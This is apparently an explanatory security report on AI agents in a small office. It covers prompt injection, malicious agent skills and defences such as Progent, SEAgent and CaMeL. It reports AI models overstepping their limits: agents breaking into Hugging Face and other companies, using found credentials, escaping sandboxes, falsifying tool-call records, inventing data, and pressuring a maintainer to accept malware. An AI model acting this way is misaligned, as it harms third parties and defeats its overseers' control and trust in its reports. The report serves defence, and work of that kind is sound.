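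The third capability, sending data out, is the hardest to recognise because an agent can do it without an email tool. It can request a web address that contains the data, load an image from such an address, or show the user a link to click. A mailbox can supply all three capabilities, since it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and sends replies. Willison lists more than a dozen products with such flaws and says vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who assemble their own agent from separate tools have no vendor to do that for them.

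Filters that look for malicious instructions are a weak substitute for limiting what an agent can reach. If a filter stops 95 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attackers also learn from their failures. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) reports a test in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adapted their attacks to each one. They beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the attack success rates originally published for the majority were near zero. The test dates from October 2025, so it doesn't cover newer defences.

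Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

A new session starts with an empty prompt, so nothing carries over from the previous conversation. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision through a person's approval or another reliable check.

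The office's appointment task has all three, and the owner could follow the rule by removing any one. The owner could let the agent read mail only from known senders, which removes A but shuts out new clients. The agent could work in a session that contains the new email and a list of free times but no invoices or old mail, which removes B. Or it could draft replies for someone to approve, which removes C. The second option suits the office best. If an email contained a hidden instruction to send invoices, the agent would have none to send, and it could still reply to clients at any hour without waiting for approval.

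Meta's version differs mainly in covering changes the agent makes as well as data it sends. Suppose an agent files invoices and cannot contact the outside world. It meets only two of Willison's conditions, so he would not expect it to leak data. But a supplier's invoice could contain hidden instructions to delete last year's records. Filing changes the contents of a private folder, so the task has all three of Meta's properties and needs supervision.

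### What the rule misses

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Willison welcomed Meta's version but later added a note to *New prompt injection papers* saying that Meta's diagram wrongly marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can unlock the door is dangerous even if it can't see any private data. It counts as having all three properties only if the owner classifies the lock as a sensitive system.

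The rule also does little to prevent harm when there is no attacker. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database with no hostile text involved. Meta says its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it can fail if a person approves a warning without reading it.

Separating sessions can fail if they share memory. Palo Alto Networks treats lasting memory as a fourth dangerous capability, because an attacker can plant harmless-looking fragments that the agent saves and combines later. In the office, the session that reads strangers' mail might save a note that a session with access to the invoices loads the next day. The stranger's text would then reach the session with the invoices, even though each session followed the rule. The two sessions therefore need separate memories.

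### The three cases in the office

| | Hostile email | Malicious skill | Colleague's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | A stranger | The skill's publisher | Someone with permission to use the agent |
| Route | Hidden text in a message | Instructions and scripts the owner installs | An ordinary chat message |
| What is at risk | Invoices and old mail | Every key the agent's account can read | The payroll folder |
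| Assumption that fails | The model can tell a client's words from the owner's orders | A skill does only what its description says | Anyone who may use the agent may see whatever it can open |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Behaviour, privilege | Design, structure | Privilege, behaviour, accountability |
| OWASP | ASI01 | ASI04 | ASI03 |
| MITRE | Indirect prompt injection, then theft through the agent's tools | Supply chain compromise, then theft of credentials | No matching case |
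| Huang (MAESTRO) | Model and framework layers | Data and ecosystem layers | Security and compliance layer is the nearest |
| Huq and Reyes | Action layer, if the email opens the door | No entry | No entry |
| Three-capability rule | Catches it | Catches the instructions but not the scripts | Misses it |

The rule only partly covers the malicious skill because a script in the skill doesn't have to fool the model. Once it starts, the script is an ordinary program with the agent's access, so it can read a key and send it away without involving the model. Only a limit outside the agent, such as a sandbox, can stop the script.

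The colleague's request contains no malware or hidden text, and many security tools would not flag it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives a similar example, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider does not. The defence is to check the permissions of the person asking. According to the guidance in Help Net Security, if someone can't open a record through the normal application, an agent acting for them shouldn't be able to either. The office agent runs under the owner's login, so the operating system can't make this check and the harness would have to.

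### How common are malicious skills?

A skill has no separate permissions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill runs inside the agent's session with whatever access the agent already has. A skill's author can list tools in its description file. The list pre-approves those tools, so at least one major agent runs them without asking the user. It does not block other tools, even though it looks like a permission request.

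The largest known campaign, ClawHavoc, targeted ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February 2026 investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to a single account. The attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own ratings and download counts. The skills stole model keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker needed only a single file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

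*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3 per cent) used the old trick of telling the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The invoice skill in the office might require a "PDF helper" that is really the malware. One cryptocurrency-theft campaign accounted for 247 of the 703 skills, so the sample reflects a few busy attackers more than the full range of possible attacks.

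Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary enormously, mainly because the studies count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026; main result reported in *SkillProbe*, 2026) scanned skills for weaknesses, whether or not anyone meant harm. A later study, summarised in *SKILLLITE* (2026), counted only skills whose malicious behaviour researchers had confirmed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports cases its researchers confirmed by hand. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) re-examined skills that automatic scanners had flagged.

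| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | 26.1% had at least one vulnerability |
| Study summarised in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 skills | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | All ClawHub skills and the 100 most used on skills.sh | 76 confirmed malicious, counting copies separately |
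| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 skills, of which scanners flagged 2,887 skill-and-repository pairs for review | 15 pairs still suspicious (0.52% of those flagged) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 listings, July and August 2026 | About 5% judged a threat; half could run shell commands; 13% could reach credentials |

Marketplace scanners raise many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8 per cent of its skills, while those of another marketplace, SkillsDirectory, flagged 6 per cent. When the researchers compared flagged skills with the GitHub projects they came from, nearly all the suspicious behaviour had an ordinary explanation. But ClawHub hosts its skills itself, and skills without a GitHub project can't be checked this way, so the comparison may have missed many of the skills most like those in ClawHavoc.

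The confirmed counts are minimums. According to Pandey and colleagues, the study of 98,380 skills ran only the 4,287 that looked suspicious in an initial scan. *Agent Skills in the Wild* also notes that marketplaces remove malicious skills once someone detects them, so any later sample contains too few. Pandey and colleagues' own figure of 5 per cent may instead be too high, because people had not finished reviewing the flagged listings.

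The risk also depends on when and where the owner gets skills. If the office had installed three skills at random from a collection in which 0.16 per cent were malicious, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would have been about 0.5 per cent. *SKILLLITE* cites a Cisco estimate that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20 per cent of the registry. At that rate, the chance would have been 49 per cent. Both figures are illustrations, since people don't choose skills at random but pick ones that look popular, and the ClawHavoc attackers faked popularity.

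A skill can be risky even if its author meant no harm. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials in published skills, where anyone could copy them. They also found 121 skills supplied from seven abandoned GitHub repositories. An attacker could take over those repositories and replace the skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. A skill that was safe when the owner read it may therefore become unsafe later.

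An owner can't learn much from what a skill declares. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable description file declared any tools, and Pandey and colleagues found that 59 per cent of those declarations understated what the skill could do. The office has only three tasks, and it is safest to install no public skills. If the office needs one, someone should read every file, refuse any extra download, and keep a fixed copy.

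### Whether to deploy the agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For repetitive tasks, they also suggest asking whether an agent is needed, since using a simpler tool or dropping the task may be less risky. Until standards and testing improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency. Palo Alto Networks concludes that one product, OpenClaw, "is not designed to be used in an enterprise ecosystem."

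The case for constraining agents instead is that people already use them. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security firm Sophos, says companies are deploying agents with all three dangerous capabilities and concentrates on reducing the damage they can do. NIST also expects local agents to remain in use. A ban can lead people to use agents secretly, so that nobody lists what the agents can access or removes their keys. Help Net Security cites 2025 IBM research in which organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI use paid $670,000 more per breach on average. That figure covers AI in general and doesn't show that ungoverned use caused the extra cost. Sophos and Amazon sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in deployments that need protecting.

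The two positions overlap, since most of the agencies' guidance explains how to control agents, and it recommends starting with low-risk tasks and widening access in stages. They disagree mainly over sensitive tasks, where the agencies advise against using agents and the other side relies on its controls. The agencies have the better argument wherever a mistake is irreversible, because nobody has shown that a model will reliably refuse a hostile instruction. For other tasks, good limits can lower the risk enough to make using an agent reasonable.

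The owner should therefore decide task by task, asking what would happen if the model did everything an attacker wanted and whether anyone could undo it. The office can start with appointments, where the worst result is a wrong booking or an embarrassing reply, as long as the agent sees only the new message and the free times. Invoices should wait until the agent can open only their folder, can't send them out, and can't touch the backups. A person should keep operating the door for now, because nobody can undo a burglary. The agent should take over only once something other than the model checks each visitor against the bookings.

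## When the agent itself takes more access than its task needs

The deletion at PocketOS happened without an attacker, because the agent was blocked on its task and had access to a stray token. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their models had gone beyond their tasks, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. Most of these cases come from training or testing with reduced safeguards, so they can't be used to estimate how often an office agent would do the same. The companies' reports are still the most detailed record of how models go beyond their tasks.

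### How a blocked task leads to extra access

A failed tool call doesn't end the agent's loop. The model sees the error and can propose another route. In the office, that could go like this:

1. The agent tries to download an invoice from a supplier's website, which rejects the password.
2. The model proposes searching the disk for a newer password. The operating system allows the search because the agent runs under the owner's account.
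3. The search turns up the key to the backup server in the owner's personal folder.
4. The agent logs in to the server, finds an old list of passwords, and tries them until one works.
5. It downloads the invoice, files it and reports success.

The owner sees a correctly filed invoice and no sign that the agent accessed the backup server. NIST warns that agents working from broad instructions may try several ways to reach a goal, using tools or data that nobody expected.

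OpenAI published a real example on 16 September, which IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) summarises along with five other reports. Someone asked a model a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. The model searched public code repositories, found an exposed API key and used it without authorisation. It couldn't get the figures with the key, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source it had been asked to use. Hiding the key would have prevented the unauthorised access, but might not have stopped the model from inventing figures.

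### Three causes

An instruction may fail to say where the task ends. In another of OpenAI's reports, a user asked an unreleased model for the names of lakes above a certain size. The model worked out the correct answer with a short program, but its instructions called for a citation from the browser. Without asking the user, it uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite the file. An instruction may also contain an ambiguous name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Similarly, an office agent told to delete the old Henderson files could delete the wrong client's files if the office has two clients called Henderson.

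Training can also reward an agent for finishing a task by any means. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's results and strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the scoring program checks only the result, it also rewards shortcuts, a problem known as reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software package. The agent obtained the original through a flaw in the test system, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

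Finally, a boundary may exist only as an instruction. According to *OpenAI models escaped a cyber test*, OpenAI told a model to publish some test results only on Slack, the workplace chat service. The model then read public instructions asking participants to submit their work on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub anyway. Ziv Karliner, head of Pillar Security, argues in an SC Media column that a policy an agent is expected to follow is different from a control that stops it.

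The remedy depends on the cause. The owner can rewrite an unclear instruction and enforce a rule with a technical control, but only the developer can change the model's training.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

All three causes were present in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

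OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a particular weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. It left off some of the safeguards used in its customers' versions to see what the models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

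Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. This is the best evidence that blocked tasks drove the behaviour.

Agents that got stuck found flaws in a shared internal service that let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The agents later exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get further into its systems.

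The two accounts differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI stresses that agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the effort went into learning how the scoring program worked. Many agents had already obtained their flag by a shortcut, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the program would check how they had got it and fail them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

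The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached five customer datasets that appeared related to the test, internal credentials, one database and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

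OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked the shared service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. The alert that exposed the activity came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

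The company then quarantined the research model, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also told staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. SC Media reports that Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company.

The independent investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. They could not run the research model, and Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why OpenAI didn't give them access. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. In about 7 per cent of those, agents had falsified the recorded result of a tool call. All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments,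 but they show that an agent with enough access can alter the record of what it did.

### Disclosures from July to October

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records, and more disclosures followed. Several cases involve Irregular, a firm that runs security tests for AI developers. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* and Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) list most of the main cases by date, and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* adds details of Meta's.

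| Made public in 2026 | Company | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's research systems | Models worked around controls in a test with reduced safeguards |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three models got into three organisations' systems | Test machines had internet access by mistake |
| 5 August | Meta | A model got into one company and changed its internal systems | Irregular misconfigured the test |
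| 16 September | OpenAI | Six reports, including the exposed key and the uploaded file | Individual examples, with no claim about frequency |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini got into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found | The model stopped each time once it determined that the company was real |
| 24 September | OpenAI | An agent got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics | The models took actions OpenAI did not intend |
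| 9 October | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | Anthropic is changing its training |
| 23 October | Anthropic | Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malware | Newer models are less likely to do this |

Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). This corrects ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, which says they escaped a sandbox. The prompt had told the models they had no internet access, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Irregular says Meta's case was the same environment problem and involved no sandbox escape, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). One tester's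 mistake may explain several of the disclosures, so they aren't independent.

They are also incomplete. Anthropic used AI agents to search its transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January, in which a model accidentally made its own target unreachable. Willison's *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (2026) records that Google knew about its three cases in July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders published them.

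There is no reliable count of these incidents. METR had documented 44, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September that its models might have affected them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of episodes under review, most with no known harm. These figures count different things, from well-described cases to any action an evaluator would consider problematic.

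Rates vary just as widely with the test:

- Anthropic's first search found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500.
- Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in a test that offered no other way to finish the task.
- The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards.

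None of these is an estimate for an office agent.

### Is the model or its setup to blame?

One side treats these as failures of ordinary security. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* calls the Hugging Face break-in more of a containment story than an attacker story, and applies the same lessons to Anthropic's cases. Anthropic likewise considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said clearly which systems were out of bounds.

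The other side blames the models' tendencies. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says the attack on Hugging Face demonstrates misalignment, meaning a model pursues its task in ways its developers don't want. OpenAI's own report also lists misalignment among the causes. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot.

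For an agent that meets an obstacle, the disagreement is about two parts of one calculation:

P(overreach) = P(task is blocked) × P(agent tries for extra access, once blocked) × P(nothing stops it, once it tries)

People who blame operations focus on the last term, while those who blame the model focus on the middle one. The two are hard to separate because the setup also affects what the model tries. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and standing instructions. This is strong evidence for the operations side, although it comes from OpenAI and favours OpenAI's own product.

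But a bad setup doesn't explain why models behaved differently once they had signs that a target was real. In Anthropic's cases, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was in a real company's systems and continued. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that the three faced different situations, so this was not a controlled comparison. At Hugging Face, a few of the agents active on the message board during the main attack declined to take part, but more than 90 per cent joined in, even though they often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

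A purely operational explanation is hardest to apply to Mythos 5's attempt to get malware into someone else's project. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack once it had started, even after telling it that the developers were real. The model therefore had the information it needed to stop. The operational explanation fits the start of many of these incidents, but the models' tendencies explain why some continued.

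A controlled experiment could measure how much each factor contributes. Researchers would give several models the same blocked tasks in one harness, then run one model in several harnesses. They would vary whether the task is possible, whether the instructions offer a way to stop, and whether a boundary is enforced or only stated. They would also have to count the attempts that controls stopped, because counting only successful break-ins could make a model look well behaved when it had tried to break in and been blocked. To test the role of training, they would need versions of the model from different training stages and the tasks that earned rewards.

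METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models and analyse training data, but outsiders rarely get that access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that public incident databases don't systematically record the information needed to identify causes. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*, Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic says METR will also be able to run the relevant models.

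### What applies to an office computer

The office agent runs a released model with its usual safeguards, and nobody asks it to break into anything. It also works alone, without hundreds of other agents sharing discoveries. The attack on Hugging Face is therefore a poor guide to what the owner should expect.

The found-credential route needs none of those special conditions, only an obstacle and a secret that the agent can read. An office has plenty of readable secrets, and obstacles are common because passwords expire, folders move and suppliers' websites go down. Suppose the office agent hits 20 dead ends a month and looks for unauthorised access in 1.5 per cent of them, the rate from the Opus 5.5 test. The chance of at least one attempt would be 26 per cent in a month and 97 per cent in a year. The true rate could be far lower, but the calculation shows why even a small rate matters for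 an agent that runs continuously.

The owner also can't count on noticing when an agent takes extra access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected its models in their systems. At the office, the agent would be using the owner's keys from the owner's computer, so its activity would look even more normal.

Removing stray keys is the most dependable fix, because it works regardless of why the agent looks for them. The reach calculation shows which to remove first, and credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from any that remain. The owner should also give the agent an acceptable way to fail, such as an instruction to stop and send a message if a login doesn't work. OpenAI is now training its models to do something similar, by rewarding them for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. Instructing an agent to stop may reduce its attempts to find other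 keys, but can't guarantee that it will never try.

Narrower permissions will also block more tasks. If an owner removes the agent's access to a folder it sometimes needs but leaves a key to the backup server on the disk, the agent could use that key to get around the restriction. Owners should therefore remove stray keys before they narrow permissions.

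## Write the permissions

After removing stray keys, the owner can decide what the agent may do with its remaining access. For example, the office agent needs a mailbox, but it doesn't need to send attachments to strangers. A permission is a rule that sets such a limit, and it is dependable only if software outside the model enforces it.

Ordinary code can enforce the owner's rules by giving the same answer to the same request every time, even when a persuasive email prompted the request. Rules written into the agent's instructions are less reliable. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the model applies security guidance in an agent's text files, so text that enters the prompt later can override it. A second model acting as a guard is no more certain than a filter, and Christodorescu and colleagues note that nobody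 can prove a language model will always apply a policy.

Models don't reliably keep to narrow access on their own either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases.

### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine is software outside the model that checks each proposed action against written rules. When the model proposes a tool call, the harness gives the engine the tool's name, the call's arguments (details such as a recipient or file name) and some context, such as the time and the current task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a typical procedure:

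1. The engine picks out the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the rules that forbid something. If the call meets the conditions of any of them, the engine refuses it.
3. It tests the rules that allow something. If the call meets the conditions of one of them, the call runs.
4. If no rule matches, the engine refuses the call.

For any call c, this comes to:

c runs ⇔ no forbid rule matches c, and at least one allow rule matches c

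Because of the fourth step, the owner doesn't have to foresee every attack, only describe the work.

Checking the arguments of a tool call matters as much as checking which tool is called. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but, by default, don't authorise each call. With those defaults, an office agent with an email tool could send anything to anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes applying least privilege to the list of tools, the need for each call, its arguments, the data it returns to the model, and any authority the agent passes to a helper.

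The engine also needs a rule for what happens after a refusal. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. Its default message gives the reason and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This lets harmless tasks continue, but it could also lead the office agent to look for the backup server's key. The office's message should therefore tell the agent to stop and report the problem.

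### Five designs

| Design | What a rule depends on | Example in the office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | The agent's job | The "assistant" role can use the mailbox, calendar, invoice folder and lock | Every task gets the access of the whole job |
| Attributes | Labels on tools and data, or circumstances such as the time | The agent can open files labelled "invoice" during office hours | Someone has to label everything correctly |
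| Mandatory access control | Central rules that the agent cannot relax | After reading outside mail, the agent can't use a high-risk tool | Broad rules can block legitimate work |
| Permissions for each task | The current request | To move one client's meeting, the agent can change only that booking | Something has to work out what the request needs |
| Data tracking | Where each piece of data came from | An address found in an email can't become the recipient of an invoice | The agent has to plan before it sees the data |

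Fixed roles are the simplest to set up. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan objects that an agent with a fixed role has every tool the role might need, whatever the task. He proposes keeping the role as an upper limit, narrowing it for each task, and banning certain combinations of tools. Most newer systems mix designs this way.

### Progent: permissions for each task

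Progent uses a language model to write the rules and ordinary code to enforce them. In its main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The agent then finds that it has to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the language model proposes also allowing tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the language model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient.

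By this point the policy model is reading text that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that works out by logic whether one set of conditions always implies another. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change can skip approval only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. If one of the emails contains a hidden order to forward the inbox, and this leads the policy model to propose a rule that allows sending email, the solver flags the change as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

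Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles email, banking, travel and Slack while encountering hidden instructions meant to redirect it. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent still completed its ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. In both tests the system automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules and expansions on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of the changes were expansions, so reviewing them would have taken little work.

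The first policy accounted for most of the reduction in attack success on AgentDojo, cutting the rate to 2.5 per cent without any later changes. That is encouraging for the office, whose rules can stay fixed.

The tests mainly used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop those attacks, because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. It also warns that hostile text could lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver makes any loosening visible, but a careless approver can still accept it.

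### SEAgent: mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that the programs running on the system can't change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) applies this to agents with SEAgent, a framework that uses attribute-based rules.

In SEAgent, each tool has five labels. Three describe the operation: whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; and how sensitive it is. The other two describe whether the output is trustworthy and whether it is personal. While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others. Rules forbid certain paths through the graph. One supplied rule blocks any path from unchecked external content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high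 sensitivity.

No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.1 per cent succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured ordinary work on another benchmark, API-Bank, where the agent's tool calls were correct 68.3 per cent of the time with SEAgent and its memory component, compared with 73.0 per cent without protection. When tested without that component, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks. Checking the rules took a few thousandths of a second.

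Both wrongly blocked tasks involved reading Wikipedia and then booking an appointment or recording health data. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would unblock both tasks. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let an attacker's text through.

The office would have the same problem every day, because its appointment task means reading a stranger's email and then changing the calendar. The supplied rule blocks all bookings that arrive by email if the owner labels the calendar moderately sensitive, but doesn't protect the calendar if the owner labels it low-sensitivity.

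SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, the opposite of Progent's default. This helps explain why it rarely gets in the way, but the owner has to foresee each dangerous path. Its design is also based on the assumption that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to, so it doesn't cover accidents like the one at PocketOS.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

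Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to split an agent's work between two models. The first model, the planner, receives the user's request but none of the data. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. The second model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and extracts what the program needs, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.

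In the office, the planner might write a program that reads the new email, has the second model extract the requested time, and adds a booking. An instruction hidden in the email to forward invoices can't add a step, because the planner has already written the program and never reads the email.

Hostile text can still change a value, such as the time or a name. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels and allows or denies the call. For example, it could refuse to send private data to anyone who isn't a permitted reader.

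In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*). They ran it without any policy functions, so the results measure only the effect of protecting the plan. The average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent.

The attacks that still succeeded all did so because one agent copied text from an untrusted source into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. A modified version, multi-CaMeL, passes such text through a separate channel that the second agent's planner can't read, and no attack succeeded against it. The office has only one agent, but it would face this problem if the owner added another to handle invoices.

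CaMeL reduces task success much more than Progent or SEAgent. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, individual CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL by another 3.2. One reason is that the planner has to write its program before it sees any data, so it can't adjust the plan when the data is unexpected. The drop from individual CaMeL was smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 points.

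An agent can do the wrong thing even when its plan is perfectly protected. Ji and colleagues set up a smart home in which the owner told a CaMeL agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message claiming that the guest had a different ID. The agent followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access. A policy function that refused any ID from a message would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the owner's genuine request.

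### Security gained and tasks lost

| System | Test of security | Successful attacks without it | With it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% | Correct tool use fell from 73.0% to 68.3% on API-Bank |
| CaMeL in each agent | Multi-agent version of AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% | Task success fell by 21.6 points on industrial tasks |
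| Multi-CaMeL | Multi-agent version of AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0% | A further fall of 3.2 points |

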